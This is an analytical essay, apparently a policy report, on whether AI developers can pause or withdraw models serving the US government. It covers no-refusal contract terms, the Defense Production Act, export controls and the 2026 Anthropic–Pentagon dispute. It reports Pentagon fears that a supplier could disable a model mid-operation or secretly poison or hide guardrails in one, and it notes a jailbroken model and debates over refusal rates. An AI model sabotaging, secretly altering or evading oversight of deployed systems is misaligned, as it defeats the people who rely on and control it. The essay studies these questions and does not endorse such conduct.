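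Both descriptions could be accurate if the limits mostly restate what the law already forbids, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they do. After criticism of the deal, OpenAI announced an amendment in early March under which the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. How much the amendment prohibits depends largely on the meaning of "deliberate". Later that week The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI had still released only snippets of the text. These terms all restrict how the model is used, and none of the published wording covers what happens if OpenAI decides the model itself is unsafe.

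Even less is public about Google and xAI. The Intercept obtained their prototype agreements of July 2025 but was still waiting for the documents that cover classified networks. The Decoder presumed that the other suppliers had accepted OpenAI's usage terms, which is a reasonable guess. One of the contractors said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*.

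Under GSA's March draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The draft expressly does not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A refusal stored in the weights could therefore stay, but the supplier would probably have to remove a filter that it runs on its own computers. The ban might also cover a safety pause, because a decision to stop serving a distrusted model is also a discretionary policy, and the draft makes no exception for it. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the final clause but doesn't mention the no-refusal term, so it is unclear whether GSA kept it.

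The Pentagon asked OpenAI for work that would change its models' weights. A contract document labelled P00003 requires the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that it had rejected this language in a draft, that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

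The records are less consistent than those denials suggest. Biddle had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those he received was marked as a draft. Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed contract, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and days later said the document was not the final version. The agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but its text is entirely blacked out.

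A low refusal rate is not necessarily reckless. Consumer models refuse a great deal of ordinary military work, and a sorting system that refuses to process every report about explosives is of little use to an intelligence service. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks "low refusal rate" probably means few safeguards or none. Either reading is possible because the wording doesn't specify any tasks or a rate.

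The March draft allows the government to suspend use of a system until the supplier has dealt with performance problems. The final clause allows it to suspend use "at any time". The March draft gives the supplier no matching right. Companies usually reserve one in their own terms of service, but the final clause still overrides those terms wherever they conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The government's standard terms for commercial purchases, which the clause supplements, have long required contractors to keep working while a dispute is unresolved.

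A supplier with enough bargaining power could still get a clause letting it suspend the system. For any individual order, the March draft lets the two sides revise the licence, the no-refusal term and the rules on updates. The sorter's maker could therefore ask for such a clause, and an agency that badly wanted the sorter might agree, though a small company competing with seven others probably wouldn't ask.

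The March draft asks a supplier to make a "reasonable effort" to offer a replacement model alongside the old version for 30 days before retiring the old one, or 15 days for a minor update. In an emergency, the supplier could argue that a reasonable effort does not include running a dangerous model for another month. It could not make this argument if the clause required the overlap without the words "reasonable effort."

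The draft requires the supplier to tell the government within seven days about a change to the service that weakens its safeguards or makes its answers less accurate. According to FedScoop, a similar duty survived in the final clause. But if the sorter's maker finds that the sorter has been burying reports since the day it arrived, the duty may not apply, because nothing has changed. The draft's separate rule on incidents is mainly about computer security. The government can ask for a list of known limitations, but it has to take the initiative.

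A developer can't stop a model over a fault it can't detect. The March draft requires "eyes off" handling, which lets the supplier's staff read government data only when necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. A ministry has good reason to want its secrets protected this way, but the rule also means that nobody at the company will read a month of rankings and notice which reports end up at the bottom.

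OpenAI's February agreement partly offsets these pressures by placing company engineers inside the armed forces, including at combatant commands, to help staff use the system. The engineers may notice faults, but it is unclear whether they can act on them because the section headed "System Oversight" is blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI papers, though it had not yet received those companies' comparable agreements. All four of the 2025 contracts provide for "risk forecasting" exercises, in which the companies warn the Pentagon about dangers in their coming models. These exercises give developers a regular occasion to raise an alarm but no right to act on it. Khlaaf objects to the arrangement because companies report on the risks of their own products.

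The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon, as the customer, has the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. The final GSA clause addresses part of this problem. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the supplier must give the government commercially reasonable means of human oversight and intervention, along with a summary of the steps that the system records. The government therefore has the means to intervene and most of the evidence it needs to decide whether to do so.

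The licence in the March draft ends with the contract, and the supplier must then delete the government's data. That is enough to end a hosted service. If the ministry has a copy on its own computers, it loses the right to use it but keeps the files, and the draft does not require the government to erase them. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists exit planning among the subjects of the final clause. An agreed exit period would keep even an unsafe model in use, unless the contract makes an exception for safety.

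### How reliance raises the cost of stopping

A supplier could have every right in the middle column of the table and still have a customer ministry that cannot do without its model. Suppose the ministry receives 4,000 reports a day and each takes three minutes to read. Reading them all takes 200 hours, or 25 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Once the model is sorting the reports, the ministry keeps ten analysts to read the 1,600 with the highest scores and moves the other fifteen elsewhere.

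Now the maker discovers that the sorter buries one of the 20 truly urgent reports that arrive each day. If the ministry switches it off, ten analysts reading at random will get through 40% of the pile and miss 12 urgent reports a day instead of one. If it had kept all 25 analysts, they would miss none. The fault is identical in both cases, yet only the ministry that kept its staff can afford to switch the sorter off. (The comparison assumes that the sorter buries reports at random. If it hides the very reports that would reveal an attack, one miss could be worse than the other 12 together.)

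Hiring the fifteen analysts back would take months, since each needs a security clearance. A replacement model may come sooner, but its supplier's engineers need clearances as well, and the software needs an authorisation to operate, the formal approval to run on a military network. Somebody then has to connect it to the databases and displays that the old model fed. Staff also have to rewrite and retest their instructions, because two models can respond differently to the same request.

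Hegseth's memorandum gives military units reasons to become reliant on AI. He directs officials to measure how much each AI system is used and what it contributes to missions, and to base future funding mainly on the results. Exercises that don't use AI in a meaningful way face a budget review. A commander who keeps fifteen analysts in reserve in case the sorter fails will look wasteful by these measures.

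The best-known project in the memorandum is GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to military and civilian staff. The department launched it in December 2025 for its 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, and Hegseth wants it available at every level of classification. All 3 million may use the platform, but surely far fewer would have to stop work without it. Many probably use it for drafts and summaries they could write themselves, as office workers elsewhere use chatbots.

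Other parts of the policy reduce reliance, at least on any single company. Hegseth tells programme managers to build systems from interchangeable parts, with enough documentation for outsiders to connect a new component without the original contractor's help. GSA's March draft likewise bars formats that tie an agency to one vendor. If these rules work, a developer could withdraw a faulty model with less harm to the people using it. The developer would also have less influence, because the ministry could install a competitor's model.

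Anthropic's Claude was for a time the only such model on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept, US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", after talks with Anthropic had failed and Hegseth had banned the company. His order allowed up to six months of further service, so this use did not necessarily breach the ban. It suggests that commanders found Claude too useful to drop at the start of a war, even though their department had just declared Anthropic a risk.

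Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He would have needed someone to tell him that such work was taking place before he could stop the model over a fault in it.

The Pentagon was already finding replacements for Claude. Altman admitted that OpenAI's deal was "definitely rushed", and further agreements followed that spring. The German broadcaster DW counted seven suppliers on the day of the main announcement and reported that ChatGPT and other systems would take Claude's place. Sources told Defense One that it would take three months or more to regain a tool as capable, but the agreements were signed much faster than that. Anthropic was willing to go on supplying Claude for everything except two uses, so this was not a case of a developer stopping a system for safety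 reasons. But the Pentagon now has several suppliers instead of one, so the next company to object will be easier to replace.

### When a supplier limits service

Soldiers have good reason to fear that a supplier could shut off a system they depend on. A unit that advances because a model has located the enemy's guns is exposed if the model stops working partway through. The developer usually knows nothing about the operation, so it can't weigh the harm of stopping against the harm of continuing. It may also be reacting to a false alarm. Even if no shutdown happens, a careful commander will hold back people and equipment in case one does. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Khlaaf called it worrying that private corporations can make decisions in war that belong to states.

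Ukraine's experience with Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, gives some support to that fear. Ukrainian forces came to depend on Starlink soon after Russia's invasion in 2022. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. According to the report, troops lost contact with one another, surveillance drones lost their connection, and an attempt to surround Russian forces at the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

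The better-known episode took place near Crimea in the same month, when Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. According to Walter Isaacson's corrected account, Musk refused an urgent request to turn on coverage there because he feared the attack would start a much larger war. Isaacson had first written, in his 2023 biography *Elon Musk*, that Musk ordered coverage switched off during the approach, but coverage had never extended that far. Declining to extend a service is milder than cutting it off in the middle of an attack, though the result was much the same for the crews steering the drones.

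Neither customer gave up Starlink, because nothing comparable was available. Ukraine kept using it, and in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had contracted with SpaceX to provide the service there. No Pentagon contract had covered the request over Crimea. In September 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available for operations. The Associated Press reported that officials were discussing whether future contracts should say explicitly that the military could use what it bought in war. The any-lawful-use clause of 2026 addresses much the same concern.

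In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud computers. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. It relied on its own business records because it would not look at the customer's files. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's other work for the ministry continued.

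By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the archive. The Guardian's sources said that the unit did so within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The surveillance probably continued after Microsoft ended its own part in it.

Musk and Microsoft both objected to what the customer was doing, and neither thought the product was defective. A developer that withdrew a misaligned model would face the same two kinds of customer. Those with no alternative would press it to restore the service and would write stricter contracts next time. Others would switch to a competitor's model, which might well have the same fault if the two companies train their models in similar ways.

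## The laws a government can use to compel a developer

When a developer refuses the government's terms or ends its contract, the government can compel it only as far as the law allows. In the United States, the main law the government could use is the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose drafters had steel mills and tank factories in mind. No court appears to have ruled on what the act lets the government demand of an AI developer, so lawyers have to argue from its wording and a few older disputes.

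### How a priority order works

The act gives its powers to the president, who has delegated them to several departments. The Commerce Department handles most industrial goods and services and lets the Pentagon put priority ratings on its own orders. A rating is a code on a purchase order. Orders rated DX, the top grade, go ahead of those rated DO, the ordinary grade, and both go ahead of unrated orders.

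Suppose the Pentagon wants the report sorter, but its maker has already promised the necessary computers to a bank. A rated order would require the maker to serve the Pentagon before the bank. The government routinely uses this power for defence purchases, including software, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

The same section of the act gives the president a much broader power to require a company to accept a contract, and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, has documented that presidents have rarely used the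 allocation power since the 1950s, so courts have had few chances to set its limits.

Commerce Department regulations give a company 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. The company may refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. It may also refuse to supply an item it does not sell, or one it makes only for its own use and has not supplied to anyone in the past two years. The regulations do not list a belief that the product is dangerous as a ground for refusal, and the department can override the listed grounds in a particular case.

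Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and if the company defies it, a judge can impose escalating fines.

The act shields a company from damages for anything that results from obeying an order, even if a court later declares the order invalid, so the bank could not recover its losses from the sorter's maker. If the sorter buried a warning about an attack, the victims might face the same defence. But the protection does not include reimbursement. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government repay chemical companies for settling veterans' claims over Agent Orange, a herbicide they had made under the act.

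Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived them that November until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The same report lists the immunity clause among the few sections that never expire. The service's updated *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to 30 September 2026. The stopgap budget law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) extended the powers again, to 11 December. President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The powers were still in force in early December 2026, with about a week left.

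A pending bill would renew them until 2031 but would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The limit may not restrain a determined president much, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

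### Three orders the government might give

An order to keep supplying an existing model is the easiest to defend. If the Pentagon already buys the sorter, it is asking for a product the company already sells, and a priority rating on the contract may be enough. The company would have better grounds to refuse if it had withdrawn the sorter from every customer, because it could then claim that it no longer supplies the item. That claim would be weak if the company still sold the same model to banks.

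The question becomes harder if the government also wants the company to drop its use restrictions. Rozenshtein expects the government to argue that the weights are identical and only the terms have changed. The company would reply that it has never offered anyone the model without those terms, so the government is demanding a new product. Rozenshtein cites another lawyer who has analysed the act, Charlie Bullock, who thinks neither argument is a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein himself thinks the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses favours the government.

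An order to retrain the model without safeguards would be more likely to fail. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Baker argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers from vague statutes. But some federal agencies already read the act as covering products a company does not ordinarily make. The act's definition of services also includes the development of a critical technology item, and the government could claim that retraining fits this definition.

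Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The government would start from a stronger position against an AI company, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, whereas the FBI relied on a general statute about court orders. The company could argue on free-speech grounds that its training choices are editorial and that the state cannot force it to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether this argument holds for AI models.

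Rozenshtein does not discuss an order to continue a paused training run, but the same legal questions apply. The unfinished model is not yet a product, no customer has received it, and the company may have intended it only for internal research, so the order looks like a demand for something the company does not supply. The government could again rely on the words about developing critical technology. It would have a better case if the Pentagon had already signed a contract for the new model with a delivery date, because it could then rate the contract and treat the pause as late delivery.

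The allocation power might be easier to use. It covers facilities, so the government could try to assign the idle computers to another developer willing to train a similar model. The president does something like this in the slower ending of *AI 2027*. The original developer would still be paused, but its pause would no longer hold back development elsewhere. The government could not confiscate the computers or the weights under the act, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

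Engineers can also resign. The act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so an order binds the company but doesn't oblige its staff to stay. A company could probably keep an existing model running without the staff who object, but continuing a difficult training run without them might be much harder.

A developer that objected to a formal order would most likely comply under protest, because defying it carries criminal penalties, and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. Until then, the model would keep serving the Pentagon, or the training run would continue. If the developer fears what the system might do in those days, winning in court later may not help.

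The government may not need to issue an order, because, as Baker observes, the availability of a power can be enough to bring a company to an agreement. When Hegseth threatened to use the act in February 2026, Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions*, called such a move unprecedented and predicted a wave of lawsuits. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

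### Truman and the steel mills

If the Defense Production Act did not cover an order, a president might claim that his office gave him the power anyway. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War, when steelworkers were about to strike over wages. His defence secretary had warned that a stoppage would endanger troops in the field. Hours before the strike deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them operating. The companies' managers kept running the plants on the government's behalf.

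The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but the government had not followed the Act's procedure, which it called too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. After the ruling, the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

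Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later cases than the majority opinion. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised what he does, less certain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

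*Youngstown* helps an AI developer most when the government's demand falls outside the act. A president who ordered a paused training run to resume without a statute authorising the order would have much the same difficulty as Truman. But the case gives a developer little help against a rated order for a model it already sells, because Congress has authorised orders of that kind. The final ruling came less than two months after the seizure, but the mills ran under government control for most of that time.

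The steel owners were arguing about wages and prices, so the Court did not have to weigh a safety warning from the companies against a military need. A court that had to do so might well defer to the officials with access to secret intelligence.

### The order that kept meat plants open

In April 2020 the coronavirus was spreading rapidly through American meat plants, where employees worked close together on fast production lines. Several large plants had closed, and companies warned of shortages. On 28 April Trump issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act, and many news reports described it as forcing the plants to stay open.

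The order gave the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, authority over meat and poultry supplies and told him to take appropriate action to keep processors operating under federal health guidance. It did not directly command any company to open a plant. Perdue wrote to companies and governors urging plants to operate, and raised the possibility of further action under the act, but he appears never to have issued a binding order to a particular plant.

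The order still had an effect, mainly on local health officials who had closed plants or were considering it, because the president had now declared those plants essential. Companies could cite the order to employees and regulators without having to show that it required the companies to do anything.

A House subcommittee later counted at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths among workers at the five largest meat companies between March 2020 and February 2021. The figures show how dangerous the work was in the year the government pressed for it to continue, but they do not measure the harm the order caused. Some workers fell ill before the order, and others would have caught the virus outside work or in plants that would have stayed open without the order.

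The meat industry helped write the order. According to emails that ProPublica obtained in 2020, the industry's main trade association sent the Agriculture Department a draft about a week before Trump signed a final version that closely resembled it. In 2022 the House subcommittee traced the proposal to lawyers at Tyson Foods, one of the largest producers. It also concluded that companies had exaggerated the risk of a meat shortage. The association accused the subcommittee of selecting evidence to fit its story.

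In this case the owners wanted to keep operating and sought the government's support against health officials and frightened workers. The executives of an AI company might do the same if they wanted to continue a training run that their own safety staff thought dangerous. They could quietly ask for an order, present it as compulsion, and hope for immunity if something went wrong.

A developer might not get the legal protection it hopes for. When families of dead workers sued Tyson, the company argued that the cases belonged in federal court because it had kept its plants open at the federal government's direction. Two federal appeals courts disagreed, in 2021 and 2022, because the government had encouraged the company but had not taken control of its work. An AI developer that wants the act's immunity should therefore get an actual written order.

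### Closing the service

Ladar Levison, who owned a small encrypted email service called Lavabit, found a way to make a government demand useless. In the summer of 2013, the FBI was investigating one of his customers, widely believed to be Edward Snowden, who had leaked National Security Agency secrets. The FBI wanted to record data about the customer's messages as they passed through the service. To read the encrypted traffic, it needed Lavabit's private keys, which protected all of the service's roughly 400,000 users.

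A judge ordered Levison to hand over the keys. He first supplied them on paper, in type so small that the FBI found them unusable, and the judge began fining him $5,000 a day. According to the appeals court, he provided usable keys two days later. He also closed Lavabit, so the FBI had keys to a service that no longer carried any messages. Levison did eventually comply, although people often remember him as having closed the service instead.

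NBC News reported that on the day of the closure a federal prosecutor emailed Levison's lawyer to say that Levison may have violated the court's order. Levison took this as a threat of arrest. Prosecutors never charged him over the closure. The appeals court upheld the fines in 2014, mainly because he had failed to raise his legal objections in time. It did not decide whether he had been free to close the business.

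An AI developer that closed a hosted model would have a weaker argument than Levison had. The court had ordered him to assist with surveillance, not to keep his email service running. An order under the Defense Production Act would require the service itself, so shutting it down would violate the order. Closure also wouldn't stop a copy already deployed on a classified network. And it would be much harder for the head of a company with thousands of employees and billions of dollars in investment than it was for Levison, who owned Lavabit outright.

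### Pressure through contracts and exports

A government can also put pressure on a company without ordering it to do anything, by punishing it for refusing to cooperate. The simplest way is to stop buying from it. A harsher way is to tell other contractors to stop dealing with it too, as Hegseth did in a February 2026 directive when he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amazon and Google, both major Pentagon contractors, supply much of Anthropic's computing power. A company that loses its cloud providers may be unable to train or serve any model.

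Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, argue that the Pentagon may control its own supply chain but not its contractors' private business. The government needed an act of Congress to impose similar restrictions connected to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Federal purchasing rules also let the government exclude a contractor to protect itself, but not to punish the contractor. Endrias and Rozenshtein accept that the Pentagon had a real concern about reliability, but think it could have solved the problem by not renewing the contract.

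Exclusion can keep a system running only as a threat, because a government that carries it out loses the model it wanted. A developer that has concluded its model is unsafe might even welcome the end of the contract, if it could survive losing its other customers.

Export controls can cut a company off from foreign customers and its own foreign employees without affecting the Pentagon's supply. In the June 2026 case, a Commerce Department letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. American export law can treat giving access to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had no quick way to screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after Fable 5's launch, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

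The Commerce Department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* called it novel to treat access to a model as an export. The department lifted the controls later that month, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that any developer's future models could face the same controls.

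In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had warned about models stopping during operations, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He had just become a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, responsible for the government's relations with AI developers. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* described his statement as a vow to use such tools against companies that did not cooperate. Taken alone, that could sound like a threat against a developer that wanted to switch off a system.

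According to Emil Michael, Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government learned that someone had jailbroken it (found a way around its safeguards), and the government put the company under export controls within two hours. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also named Justice Department enforcement as an available tool. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official gave a similar explanation in June, blaming the company's "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerability. Both accounts come from the government's side of the dispute.

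Michael's remarks are therefore evidence of pressure to withdraw a model the government considered dangerous, but little evidence of how it would treat a developer that wanted to pause. An official who wanted training to resume could use the same tool, imposing a licence requirement on a company's existing models and offering to lift it once the company agreed. Courts might see this as an abuse of a power meant to control exports, but the company would lose foreign revenue and the work of its foreign staff while it waited for a ruling.

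### What Chinese law requires

Advocates of an AI race often assume that Chinese developers have no choice about serving the state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 gives some support to this assumption. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for such help. Obstructing them can lead to a warning, up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution.

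An agency could plausibly use these articles to demand data from an AI company or access to its models. They don't specifically cover keeping a product in service or continuing to develop it. The law also requires agencies to act lawfully and respect the rights of individuals and organisations, and Chinese officials cite that language when foreign governments object. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, has argued that the wording matters less than whether a company could successfully refuse, since Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party.

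China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 comes closer to the American Defense Production Act. Once the state has formally ordered mobilisation, it may requisition civilian resources if its reserves cannot meet military needs, and organisations must accept this. Computers would probably qualify. The Defense Production Act no longer contains an equivalent power.

China's civil-military fusion is a policy, and imposes no single legal duty on companies. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s to get the armed forces and civilian industry to share technology, research and staff. The state pursues it largely through contracts, subsidies, investment and joint laboratories. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied Chinese military purchasing records and found many private companies selling AI to the armed forces. The records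 don't show how many of those companies would have liked to refuse.

Public reports of direct pressure on Chinese AI companies mostly concern other matters. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips instead of American ones, and that technical problems with the Huawei chips delayed its next model. The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services.

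None of these reports describes an official ordering a company to keep running a model that its engineers thought unsafe. Such an order might never become public, because Article 7 would require a company that received it through the intelligence services to keep it secret.

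## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Over ten days in early 2026, the American government threatened or used several of these powers against Anthropic. On 24 February Hegseth told the company that he might either exclude it from defence work or compel it to serve the Pentagon under the Defense Production Act. By 5 March he had chosen to exclude it, but he had also required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

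Anthropic sued in two courts, and the lawsuits made public the emails, sworn statements and memoranda behind these decisions. The fullest account comes from Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who ruled on 27 August. She granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered.

### Two exceptions in a contract

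American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon contract. A month later Anthropic and GSA announced that Claude Gov would be available to all three branches of government. The military's terms of use allowed even offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, so both prohibitions were in place when officials vetted, cleared and paid the company. Lin found no sign in the government's files that the Pentagon had identified a supply-chain risk before 2 March 2026.

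In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From 4 December to 4 March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the undersecretary negotiating for the Pentagon.

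Amodei thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. In January he told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's operations. But the company also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

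A more reliable model would weaken the case against autonomous warfare but strengthen the case against mass surveillance, because it would make such surveillance easier. An official could accept that a supplier knows best how reliable its product is and still think Congress should decide whether surveillance law is adequate.

### The meeting of 24 February

Amodei and his head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck's sworn account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not describe Claude as unsafe or insecure.

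He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead designate the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

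Lin later treated the threat to compel Anthropic as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage, since an official who expects a supplier to sabotage his systems would be unlikely to force it to keep supplying them. That reasoning is persuasive if the danger is sabotage, but less so if the danger is that a supplier can refuse. A defence secretary who wants no company to hold a veto can either remove the company's restrictions or stop using the company, and Hegseth threatened to do one or the other.

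Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has had to decide whether doing so would have been lawful.

### A ban that kept the service running

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He warned the company to be helpful during that period or face "major civil and criminal consequences". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his directive, which ordered that Anthropic be designated a supply-chain risk and that military contractors boycott it, but required the company to keep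 providing its services for up to six months.

Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked access immediately, the Treasury removed it within a week, and the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile told its teams to pause work that used it. The Pentagon had six months to stop using Claude, and reportedly went on to use it in the bombing of Iran.

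On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products from all systems within 180 days.

Anthropic cannot reach the installed copies, so it could not have defied the transition order by switching them off. It could only have withdrawn its help or argued that the Pentagon no longer had a right to use the model. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a move to another supplier, so Trump was threatening to punish a refusal that the company had never made. Trump was still claiming the power to prosecute a company for failing to help an armed force that was expelling it as a danger, and he did not name a law that would give him that power.

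The plan to keep using Claude for six months, until late August, also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. If officials believed that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a battle, they took a strange risk by denouncing the company and then planning to keep its model in use. The plan makes more sense if they thought Anthropic could not disable the installed copies, or if they thought losing Claude suddenly would be worse than the danger of keeping it.

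Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the Pentagon feared

The Pentagon based its designation on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat if the company felt the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned that Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The Pentagon, he wrote, would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases or secret ways in.

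According to Michael, the danger grew during the negotiations as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operational decisions, became more hostile in the press, and questioned a use of Claude during active operations.

Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that it cannot access an installed copy, and the government did not rebut this evidence. An installed copy also cannot drift, because it does not change after installation. Before a new model goes into service, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and the Pentagon decides when to install the model.

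The government's position then narrowed. On 17 March, Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Lin that the Pentagon feared Anthropic would secretly poison a future model, and that access to installed copies was not its "true concern". Lawfare, a legal publication that covered the California case, described a concern about undisclosed guardrails built into Anthropic's products.

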